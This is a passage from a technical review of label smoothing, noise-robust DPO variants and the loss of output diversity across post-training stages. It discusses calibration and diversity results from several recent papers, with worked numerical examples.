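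*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes part of this explanation. It reproduces the tight clusters but finds that smoothing also moves the clusters of similar classes further apart, which makes those classes easier to distinguish.

### Penalizing only large distances

Liu and colleagues argue that smoothing pulls too indiscriminately, because it keeps pushing towards equal logits even when a prediction is not overconfident. Their alternative, margin-based label smoothing, penalizes a logit distance only above a limit m:

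loss = cross-entropy + λ × Σ_k max(0, l_max − l_k − m)

where l_k is the logit of class k and l_max is the largest logit. Suppose the logits are 12, 5 and 0, and m is 6. The distances from the top logit are 7 and 12, so they exceed the limit by 1 and 6 and the sum is 7. With m = 0 the sum would be 19. In the experiments λ was 0.1 and m was 6 or 10, depending on the dataset.

Here the margin m is an upper limit on the gap, whereas the target margin in a preference loss is a lower limit. SimPO's γ encourages a scaled gap of at least a certain size between two responses, while m only discourages gaps that are too large. IPO's target acts as both limits, since its squared loss also pulls the gap back when it overshoots. The capped version of DPO in *The Alignment Paradox*, which reduced confident errors in long training runs, is closer in purpose to m than to γ.

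Limiting the distances between a classifier's logits also limits its confidence. If no logit is more than m below the top one, the top probability among K classes is at most 1/(1 + (K − 1)exp(−m)). This bound is 0.98 for ten classes and m = 6, and 0.99 for 200 classes and m = 10.

The next table gives ECE for some of the networks that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Margin-based smoothing |
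|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| CUB-200-2011 (bird species), ResNet-101 | 0.068 | 0.052 | 0.028 |
| PASCAL VOC (image segmentation), ResNet-50 | 0.083 | 0.094 | 0.079 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text), convolutional network | 0.228 | 0.081 | 0.054 |

Accuracy changed little. On the bird images, it was 73.1% with cross-entropy, 74.5% with ordinary smoothing and 74.6% with the limit. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was about one point lower with the limit than with ordinary smoothing.

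Margin-based smoothing loses its advantage over cross-entropy if only the cross-entropy networks use temperature scaling. With scaling, those networks reached an ECE of 0.020 on the bird images and 0.030 on the newsgroup posts, lower than margin-based smoothing achieved without it. When both methods used scaling, margin-based smoothing again had the lower ECE, at 0.017 and 0.021.

Both kinds of smoothing need tuning. On Tiny-ImageNet, raising α from 0.05 to 0.3 increased the ECE of ordinary smoothing from 0.032 to 0.180, while accuracy stayed between 65% and 66%. With α = 0.3, the target for the correct class is only about 0.70, even for images that the network always classifies correctly. Margin-based smoothing was less sensitive to its margin, m. With m = 20, far above the best value, its ECE was about 0.03 on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, close to that of well-tuned ordinary smoothing.

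### Smoothing during instruction tuning

Next-token prediction is also classification, with one class per token. Huang and colleagues, who showed in 2025 how much calibration varies between instruction datasets, repeated each supervised run with a smoothing factor of 0.1. The table shows how ECE changed on MMLU, the set of exam questions.

| SFT dataset | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
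| Alpaca | 0.134 to 0.094 | 0.113 to 0.073 | 0.343 to 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 0.096 to 0.028 | 0.050 to 0.012 | 0.341 to 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 to 0.014 | 0.038 to 0.016 | 0.353 to 0.016 |

ECE also fell in every comparison on two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, while accuracy rose or fell by at most 1.1 points. On HellaSwag, the published values for Mistral and Gemma after training on Alpaca are identical, which looks like a copying error. These results concern the calibration of answers, and none of the runs included preference training.

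The softened target alone does not explain the improvement. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a smoothing factor of 0.1 gives the correct token a target probability of 0.90 and every other token 0.0000004. If confidence is measured as the correct letter's share of the total probability on the four answer letters, the target confidence is still above 0.99999, because almost all the smoothed probability goes to tokens other than the answer letters. Smoothing must therefore help less directly, perhaps by keeping logits smaller throughout training.

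In the Llama 3 family, label smoothing clearly helped at 8 billion parameters, helped less at 3 billion and helped least at 1 billion. Huang and colleagues explain this with a limit on how confident a model can become. The last layer computes the logits from a hidden vector with D entries. If those entries and the layer's weights are bounded, the maximum distance between the top logit and the rest grows only with √D. A large vocabulary lowers the limit on confidence further, because every token gets some probability. The table shows the highest probability any single token can reach.

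| Largest possible logit distance | 32,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 0.996 | 0.97 |

With the same bounds on weights and entries, a model needs four times the hidden size to double the distance from 8 to 16. A small model with a large vocabulary is therefore less able to become overconfident. Label smoothing cannot correct underconfidence because it only pulls probabilities towards uniform.

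Gemma-2-2B does not fit this account well. It has a small hidden size and the largest vocabulary of the three models in the ECE table, yet it was the worst calibrated without smoothing and improved the most with it. Huang and colleagues attribute this to soft-capping, which keeps Gemma 2's logits below a fixed maximum, and argue that it lets a small model become overconfident. But soft-capping can only shrink logits, which by their theorem makes high confidence harder to reach.

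Smoothing also uses more memory, because computing its loss requires the logit of every token instead of only the correct token's logit and a running total. For a batch of 8,192 tokens on Gemma-2-2B, a standard implementation used 28,000 megabytes to compute the loss and its gradients. Huang and colleagues wrote an implementation that uses 1,164 megabytes and runs faster.

### Smoothing the label of a preference pair

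A preference pair has only two possible labels, so smoothing it is simpler. Eric Mitchell proposed the smoothed version of DPO in 2023 and called it conservative DPO (cDPO). Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write it as

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z)

Here z is DPO's scaled gap, β(g − g_ref), and ε is the assumed flip rate, the share of pairs with swapped labels. This is ordinary label smoothing with two classes and α = 2ε.

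For a pair that appears in the data in only one order, the derivative of the loss is σ(z) − (1 − ε). It is zero when σ(z) = 1 − ε, so the best scaled gap is

z = log((1 − ε)/ε)

With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the scaled gap is log 9, about 2.2. Beyond that point the loss rises, so training narrows the gap again. But this limit applies only to the scaled gap, and the log-likelihood gap can move by 1/β times as much. At β = 0.1 that is 22 nats, which multiplies the ratio between the two likelihoods by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion.

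| Assumed flip rate | Best scaled gap | Change in likelihood gap at β = 0.1 | Change in likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 46.0 nats | 9 × 10^19 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 22.0 nats | 3.5 billion |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 13.9 nats | 1 million |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 4.1 nats | 58 |

A cap this loose does not prevent preference collapse. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability and β = 0.1, keeping the policy's odds at nine to one requires a flip rate of 0.445, which assumes the labels are barely more accurate than chance.

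Smoothing preference labels does not smooth the output distribution. Xie and colleagues point out that DPO fits the probability that one response is preferred, not the probability of generating it, and that smoothing softens only the preference probability. Like plain DPO, cDPO does not limit how much probability goes to responses outside the pair. In a classifier, by contrast, the softened target gives every class some probability.

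### Treating disagreement as error

Conservative DPO makes every label less certain, but it does not try to recover what the labels would have been without mistakes. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues designed robust DPO (rDPO) for that purpose. It subtracts the loss for the reversed label instead of adding it:

loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(z) + ε log σ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

If labels flip at random at rate ε, this loss averaged over the noisy labels equals the DPO loss on the clean labels.

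Suppose that 80% of people prefer A and that mistakes then flip 10% of the labels, so A wins 74% of the time in the data. With enough labels for the pair, DPO's implied preference probability is 0.74, which matches the noisy data. The cDPO probability is 0.69, further from the true 0.80, because cDPO adds smoothing when noise has already moved the win rate toward 50%. The rDPO probability is 0.80, which matches the true preference.

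Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound under which rDPO, with this correction, needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate ε of 0.1 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, offer another correction, unbiased DPO (UDPO). Its loss is, up to a constant,

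−log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)]

which is the negative log-probability of the observed label, including the chance that someone flipped it. The next table compares how strongly each loss pushes a pair's scaled gap upward when ε = 0.1.

| Scaled gap | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

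Only cDPO limits the gap for a pair with one label, because its push reverses direction when the gap grows too wide. The rDPO push never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), here 0.125, however wide the gap becomes. rDPO is therefore more likely than DPO to produce extreme likelihood ratios, even though it is meant to resist bad labels. UDPO nearly ignores pairs that the model firmly ranks opposite to their labels, which include the model's worst mistakes as well as pairs with flipped labels.

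Whether these corrections improve the calibration of preferences depends on why annotators disagree. Wang and colleagues assume that everyone truly prefers the same response in each pair, so any dissenting vote is an error. In a simulation with a 20% flip rate, the ordinary loss settled at an implied probability of 0.8, which they count as bias. If a fifth of people truly preferred the other response, 0.8 would be correct, and setting UDPO's flip rate to 0.2 for that pair would wrongly push the implied probability to 1. Their finding that overestimating the flip rate is safe also depends on this assumption of unanimity.

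Smoothing has not improved DPO's responses in practice. When Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic-HH, the improvement in win rate over the supervised model was 45.8% for DPO, 39.2% for cDPO and 51.2% for rDPO. Wang and colleagues averaged win rates over two datasets, each used with its original labels and with an extra 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. For Llama-3.2-3B, the averages were 71.4% for DPO, 70.7% for cDPO, 84.7% for rDPO and 85.9% for UDPO.

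Noise correction may not explain all of the corrected losses' lead. On the summarization dataset without added flips, rDPO won 85.9% of comparisons and DPO won 72.2%. Noise correction could still explain some of that difference, because the original labels also contain mistakes, but rDPO also takes larger steps than DPO at every gap. Neither paper separates the two effects.

Smoothing has sometimes worked better for separate reward models. When Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained policies with PPO on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, smoothing the reward model's labels raised the policy's average reward from 0.78 to 0.87. *GRAM* (2025) describes smoothing as critical for training a reward model that outputs its preference as a label token. But Wang and colleagues found little or no benefit from label smoothing in their reward models.

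β matters for noise as well. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) finds that a smaller β makes DPO more stable when individual responses are of uncertain quality, but that DPO remains vulnerable to flipped pairs. Its remedy, Dr. DPO, adds a second coefficient that controls how much each pair counts.

### A separate target for each pair

A uniform flip rate gives narrow and obvious wins the same target probability. Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO) instead gives each pair its own target, based on the difference between the two responses' quality scores. If the target is t, the loss is lowest when the scaled gap z equals log(t/(1 − t)). This is 0.41 for a narrow win with a target of 0.6, and 2.94 for a clear win with a target of 0.95. SimPO's target margin also changes the best gap, but it distorts the implied probability. With MMPO, the implied probability at the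 minimum equals the target, so its calibration depends on how well the quality scores predict people's votes.

The MMPO paper reports results for Gemma models with 7 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, whose scores come from GPT-4. On existing sets of human preferences, the models' implied probabilities had an ECE of 0.198 with DPO and 0.097 with MMPO. MMPO also ranked 67.7% of those pairs correctly, compared with 58.3% for DPO, so better ranking may account for much of the lower ECE. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) also reports a strong but imperfect correlation between the calibration of reward models and their accuracy.

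On MT-bench, where an automatic judge scores conversations out of ten, the MMPO model got 7.53 and the DPO model 7.40. Conservative DPO got 7.12 with a flip rate of either 0.1 or 0.2. In the third epoch, DPO's gap on held-out pairs rose sharply and its score dropped, while MMPO's gap stayed moderate and its score improved.

All of these ECE values concern preferences. Ray Chowdhury et al. and Wang et al. measured rewards and win rates but not calibration. Of the smoothing experiments on language models described here, only those of Huang et al. measured calibration on factual questions. It is therefore unknown whether smoothing preference labels would make a model less overconfident about facts.

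### Pairs with small or doubtful differences

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback and in a smaller dataset from Argilla have responses whose scores differ by less than 1. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score difference and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Training was slower and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was lower for groups with smaller differences.

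Discarding pairs with small differences helps only sometimes. In the MMPO experiments, plain DPO scored 7.40 on MT-bench with all of UltraFeedback and at most 7.07 after filtering. With SHP, a noisier dataset of human ratings, filtering raised the score from 6.49 to as much as 7.08.

Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, keeps pairs with small score differences but trains on them with a different loss. It first applies DPO to pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.5, in order from the largest difference to the smallest. It then runs supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the remaining 7,387 pairs, since a response that scored only slightly higher than its alternative may still be a good example to imitate. This second stage doesn't train against the rejected responses, so it avoids the conflict that can lower both likelihoods when the responses are similar. MixDPO beat DPO on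 three benchmarks with automatic judges, but Pang and colleagues did not measure calibration.

Score differences are not always available, and they do not show which labels are flipped. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use the policy's scaled gap to judge whether each label is correct, flipped or close to a tie. They standardize the gap by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. A high value counts as evidence that the label is correct, a low value as evidence that it is flipped, and a value near zero as evidence of a tie. The loss is a weighted mixture of DPO, DPO with the labels reversed, and a term that pulls the gap to zero. Training begins with ordinary DPO alone, before the policy's gaps are informative.

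A gap of zero gives a true tie the right implied probability, 0.5. But because the method subtracts the average gap, it can treat a modest preference as a flipped label. If the average scaled gap is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a scaled gap of 0.5 has a standardized gap of −1.5. The method counts this as evidence of a flip, even though the policy has moved towards the chosen response. Cho and colleagues caution that the weights are not calibrated probabilities.

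The experiments compared PLC-DPO with eight other preference methods by win rate against ordinary DPO. Averaged over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons and the next-best method 55.5%. In the main experiment, conservative DPO lost to ordinary DPO in 18 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO's lead was less consistent. On Vicuna, a set of 80 questions, it won 61.3% of comparisons with DPO, compared with 55.0% for ROPO, which filters and reweights noisy pairs. On AlpacaEval 2 the two were almost level, at 56.8% and 56.5%.

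## What preference training does to output diversity

Language models usually give less varied answers after post-training than before it. Researchers have blamed the preference stage, the supervised stage and the training data, but their effects are hard to separate when only the finished model is public. Olmo 3's developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from every stage, so others could measure how diversity changed from stage to stage.

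### Diversity at each stage of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summarization, coding, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. For models that reason before answering, they measured only the final answer.

The checkpoints come from three training lines that start from the same base model. The Think line is trained to reason step by step. It goes through supervised training on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, and then reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The Instruct line has the same three stages but is trained to answer directly, and its 2.2 million supervised examples come from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero line skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement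 learning to the base model.

The table shows how much semantic diversity, measured by embedding distance, changed at each stage. The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | Supervised stage | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

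In both the Think and Instruct lines, diversity fell most in the supervised stage. That stage has no rejected responses and no likelihood gap to widen, so a margin-based loss cannot have caused the drop.

The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their diversity, partly because training changed them less. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model.

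### Why DPO removed more from one line than the other

The Instruct line started its supervised stage from the Think model rather than the base model. By then the Think model had finished its own supervised stage and had lost 62% of the base model's diversity. The broader Instruct data restored 24 points, and DPO then removed 23. The Think line had no such recovery, so it had less diversity for DPO to remove.

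A low starting point does not explain the whole difference. DPO removed 37% of the Instruct model's remaining diversity, but only 11% of the Think model's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model has already narrowed, the chosen and rejected responses both lie close to its most likely output, which makes the gradients small. The factor that scales DPO's gradient is the same for every pair at the start of training and shrinks as the reward gap between the two responses grows, but they incorrectly describe the gradient as proportional to that gap. The updates could still be small if the gradients of the two responses nearly cancel, but the study measured outputs, not gradients.

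The preference data also differed. The roughly 260,000 Instruct pairs used the same pool of prompts with reasoning turned off, and added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. The comparison therefore changes both the starting model and the preference data.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table shows the Instruct line on five of them.

| Task | Supervised stage | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
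|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −20 | −53 | −1 | 26% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −8 | −48 | −12 | 33% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| Contested values (PRISM) | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45% |

DPO increased diversity on GSM8K before reinforcement learning reduced it again. On the news summaries, DPO removed more than half of the base model's diversity but raised the share of summaries that a judge model preferred to the reference summary from 20% to 95%. Some of the lost diversity was probably among poor summaries.

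Reasoning before answering might make answers more uniform. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block, which made the Think models answer directly. They conclude that diversity did not recover on any task. Their results support this for most tasks but not for summarization, where the final Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on TL;DR and from 0.09 to 0.22 on the news summaries. The summaries also became much worse, with win rates against the reference summaries falling from 38% to 13% on TL;DR and from 98% to 50% on news.

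### Why wording can vary while meaning narrows

Across all tasks, the average embedding distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective responses to 1.8. Yet the final Think model had higher lexical diversity, measured by n-grams, than the base model on 10 of the 15 tasks.

Under DPO's ideal policy, two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model. If the reward depends only on what a response means, training toward this policy concentrates probability on higher-reward meanings without changing the relative probabilities of different wordings of the same meaning.

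Suppose the reference model has two equally likely answers to a question, each with ten equally likely wordings, and 60% of people prefer the first answer. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives the first answer 98% of the time but still spreads its probability evenly over that answer's ten wordings. The effective number of answers, measured as the exponential of the entropy, falls from 2 to 1.1, while the effective number of distinct texts falls from 20 to 11.

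*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the ideal policy would choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if people have no strong preference between them. The paper's formula implies this only when people lean consistently towards one word. At β = 0.1, a 55% preference for one word gives it an 88% share of the output, but an even split stays even.

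The choice of measure also matters, because repetition within a single response lowers the score on the n-gram measure. A base model that repeats itself can therefore score low even if its stories differ from one another. In *Mind the Gap: Conformative Decoding to Improve Output Diversity*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) note that base models often write repetitive text when asked for a story. They measured lexical diversity with a Vendi score that compares n-gram counts between stories, and found that it fell after instruction tuning in all five models they tested.

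Karouzos and colleagues also scored responses with a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A score near 0 means the responses imply one another, 1 means they are neutral on balance, and anything higher means contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95, although embedding distance had fallen by 78% in both post-trained models. The Think model's answers therefore still disagreed with one another, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this came from a real range of views or from inconsistency.

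### How much of the loss is wrong answers

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct responses alone on six tasks with checkable answers, which shows how much of the diversity loss comes from the model making fewer mistakes. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column uses the averages in the table to divide the fall in diversity among correct responses by the fall among all responses.

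| Task | All responses | Correct responses | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
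| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

On five of the six tasks, most of the diversity loss remains after incorrect answers are removed. Karouzos and colleagues give roughly similar shares in their text, except for MBPP, where they report 38%, but their published averages do not reproduce that figure.

The HumanEval result is less reliable than the others. The calculation requires at least two correct programs for the same problem, and the base model solved only 14% of the problems in 16 attempts, so its average covers a small and probably easy part of the benchmark.

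Narrow output also makes repeated sampling less useful. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so comparing models of equal accuracy is fairer. On the algebra problems, a mathematics-trained RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. Taking the most common answer added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as varied, and 7 for Think.

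### Studies that blame the preference stage

Earlier studies suggested that preference training itself reduces output diversity. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarize text and found that PPO reduced variety in both wording and meaning. PPO maximizes a reward instead of widening a margin between two given responses, so the drop in diversity is not specific to margin-based losses.

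Peeperkorn and colleagues had each model write 50 stories for each of 53 writing prompts, all of which had at least 50 human stories. To keep base models on task, they supplied the first 20 tokens of a human story each time. Instruction-tuned models wrote significantly less varied stories than their base models on every measure, and the chat format usually reduced variety further. For OLMo and OLMo 2, they also tested the checkpoints between training stages and found that DPO had the largest effect on variety.

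In Olmo 3, by contrast, the supervised stage removed about half of the diversity on story prompts and DPO removed less than a tenth. Both studies drew their prompts from the same public collection, so the type of task is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The earlier models may have had broader supervised data, which would have left more diversity for DPO to remove. The story openings and a higher sampling temperature in Peeperkorn and colleagues' study may also have contributed.

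To restore diversity without further training, Peeperkorn and colleagues propose "conformative decoding", which uses the base model to guide the tuned model's word choices during generation. The method usually increased diversity, and quality stayed the same or improved.

### Diversity among good outputs

Shypula and colleagues object that variety is of little use if most of the outputs are bad. They propose measuring "effective semantic diversity", which counts only outputs that meet a quality standard.

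For code, they wrote 108 open-ended tasks that describe a function's input but not what the function should do, and sampled 32 programs for each. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns a value on every test input. Two valid programs count as different if their outputs differ on any test. For stories, a judge model rates quality and similarity from 0 to 1, and the score for a pair is

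quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

Suppose a base model's stories have a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2, and a tuned model's stories have a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6. The base model scores 0.07 and the tuned model scores 0.26, more than three times as high, although the tuned model's stories are much more alike.

Shypula and colleagues compared supervised and DPO checkpoints of up to 70 billion parameters from the same model families. The table gives effect sizes, which are differences in means divided by the standard deviation. Positive values mean the DPO models scored higher.

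| Measure | Code | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.51 (not significant) | +1.52 |
| Diversity without a quality standard | −1.52 | −1.61 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.96 |

There is therefore evidence that DPO increases effective diversity in stories, but not that it does so in code. Reinforcement learning increased it significantly in both. Shypula and colleagues found that, among valid programs, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than supervised ones. The preference-tuned models still had higher effective diversity overall because many more of their programs were valid.

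The code measure counts a valid program and an invalid one as different, which complicates the result. A model that writes the same working program half the time and broken code the other half scores about 0.5, even though it produces only one working program.

These findings are compatible with those from Olmo 3 because preference training can increase the number of different good answers in a fixed number of attempts while making any two good answers more alike. Someone who wants 20 usable story ideas may benefit, but someone who wants several views on a contested question may not, especially if most of the answers give the same polished view.

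### Reverse and forward KL

Many explanations of lost diversity begin with the KL penalty. RLHF and DPO use reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the policy's own responses. A response the policy never writes adds nothing to that average, so dropping it raises the penalty only slightly. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses instead, and it becomes infinite if the policy gives any of them zero probability.

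Suppose the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. If the policy writes A 99% of the time, reverse KL is 0.64 and forward KL is 1.61. If it never writes B, reverse KL rises only to 0.69. Researchers therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak in the distribution.

The direction of the penalty also changes the ideal policy. Maximizing the average reward minus β times the forward KL gives

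π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The next table shows how often each ideal policy writes A when β = 0.1 and the reference model is indifferent.

| Share of people preferring A | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | above 0.999 | 0.97 |

Forward KL keeps much more of the minority response but still exaggerates the majority's preference. This fits the proof by Xiao and colleagues that changing the divergence does not remove preference collapse.

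A method called f-divergence DPO builds such penalties into the DPO loss. For forward KL, it replaces the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) with −β π_ref/π. Slocum and colleagues tested seven settings, from reverse KL to forward KL, of this method as a baseline. They stopped at forward KL because more extreme settings produced incoherent text.

### When the training target has a single mode

According to Karouzos and colleagues, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty specifies a single-mode target by construction. In the ideal policy at β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.5 multiplies the reference model's odds by 148, so a slightly better answer gets almost all the probability. If the rewards are equal, as for two correct solutions to a mathematics problem, the odds do not change, so if the reference model writes one solution 99% of the time, the ideal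 policy does too. A better optimizer would not increase diversity in either case, because the ideal policy itself concentrates on one answer.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, stress that when responses have equal rewards, DPO's target preserves the reference model's imbalances between them. This could explain why DPO does not broaden a narrow supervised model, but not why DPO would narrow it further.

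Raising β would reduce the sharpening but hold the policy closer to the less well aligned reference model. Removing the KL penalty does not reliably prevent diversity loss either. Karouzos and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning without it because diversity rose slightly at that stage in the Think line, but diversity fell at the same stage in the Instruct line, including by 37 points on GSM8K.

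The best-supported explanation for the diversity loss in the supervised stage is narrow training data. Cross-entropy training teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples, and examples from two related teachers have a narrow distribution. The Think model's diversity fell on every task, even those with little overlap with its training prompts, which suggests that the uniform style of the answers mattered more than their topics. However, the Think and Instruct data differ in more than the number of sources. For instance, only the Instruct data include examples of function calls, and only the Think data include reasoning.

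### Choosing rare responses over common ones

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes how the preference pairs are selected. Its method, DivPO, samples a pool of responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and uses a threshold to form a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 20%, the high group contains responses scoring at least 8 and the low group those scoring at most 2. The chosen response is the most unusual one in the high group, and the rejected response is the most typical one in the low group. With a threshold of zero, DivPO selects the best and worst responses, as is often done for DPO.

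DivPO can define "unusual" by the model's own probability, word frequency or another language model's judgment. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before training, it used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. When the model trained on fresh samples, DivPO increased the diversity of these attributes by up to 30% over the starting model and up to 46% over DPO trained the same way. In a story-writing test, DivPO increased diversity by up to 75%. Win rates were similar to those of standard methods.

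These results are strong evidence that widening a likelihood gap does not by itself reduce diversity. DivPO uses the same logistic loss as DPO, with β = 0.1, yet the model trained with it produced more varied output than the starting model. DivPO differs in using typical responses as the rejected ones. Penalizing a likely output can spread probability out, whereas penalizing an unlikely one can concentrate it through the squeezing effect.

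On the same test, ordinary DPO narrowed the range of names, and it did so more when it trained on fresh samples. Its pairs contrasted correctly formatted answers with badly formatted ones, so the preferences did not favour any particular name. The ideal policy would keep each name's share among the correctly formatted answers. The ideal-policy formula therefore cannot account for the narrowing, and the cause must lie in the training process. One possibility is a feedback loop, in which a model that has begun to narrow generates ever narrower data for its next updates.

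Part of the apparent narrowing may come from the measure, which divides the number of different names by the number of valid answers. As a model produces more valid answers, names repeat more often and the ratio falls, even if the distribution of names stays the same.

### Separate control of entropy

The reverse KL penalty combines two terms. One is the cross-entropy between the policy and the reference model, which penalizes responses the reference model finds unlikely. The other is the policy's own entropy, which rewards variety. DPO gives both the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own weight, α, in a method they call soft preference learning (SPL). Its loss is

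−log σ(α × policy gap − β × reference gap)

and its ideal policy is proportional to π_ref^(β/α) × exp(r/α). Setting α = β gives DPO.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A, and the reference model writes B nine times as often as A. With β = 0.1, DPO's ideal policy writes A 86% of the time. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces this to 72%, because it weakens both the amplified preference for A and the reference model's bias toward B. In effect, SPL applies a temperature of α/β to whole responses. Unlike a token-level temperature, this preserves the ranking of responses by likelihood.

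Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preference data with different values of α. They compared SPL with DPO at higher sampling temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. SPL gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with ordinary temperature scaling in all nine pairings of these measures. In six of those pairings, it also beat three methods that exclude unlikely tokens.

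They then tested whether diversity helps with mathematics. The next table shows the share of problems each model solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Method | GSM8K, medium | GSM8K, hard | MATH, medium | MATH, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.3% | 48.8% | 69.1% | 28.0% |
| DPO, sampling temperature 1.1 | 80.2% | 54.1% | 62.7% | 30.6% |
| SPL, α/β = 1.1 | 81.1% | 58.3% | 62.0% | 29.2% |
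| SPL, α/β = 1.2 | 74.4% | 43.1% | 67.0% | 31.9% |

SPL helped only on hard problems, and the better setting differed between GSM8K and MATH. DPO did best on medium problems. The test used 200 problems from each dataset, so each difficulty group was small. When both methods also excluded very unlikely tokens, DPO did better on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did better on the hard MATH problems.

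SPL also affected calibration. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, the DPO model had a higher calibration error than the supervised model it started from. Raising α reduced the error to below the supervised model's, while accuracy stayed similar. These runs used the same starting model, preference data and β, so they are better evidence than comparisons between finished models that the preference loss affects calibration.

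Yu and colleagues extend the idea to coding agents, which carry out long sequences of commands and edits. Their preference pairs contrast attempts that pass tests with attempts that fail. They add an entropy bonus alongside the KL penalty, which leads to the same ideal policy as SPL. If the reference model is nine times as likely to produce one correct solution as another, and the bonus and penalty have equal weights, the ideal policy is only three times as likely to produce it.

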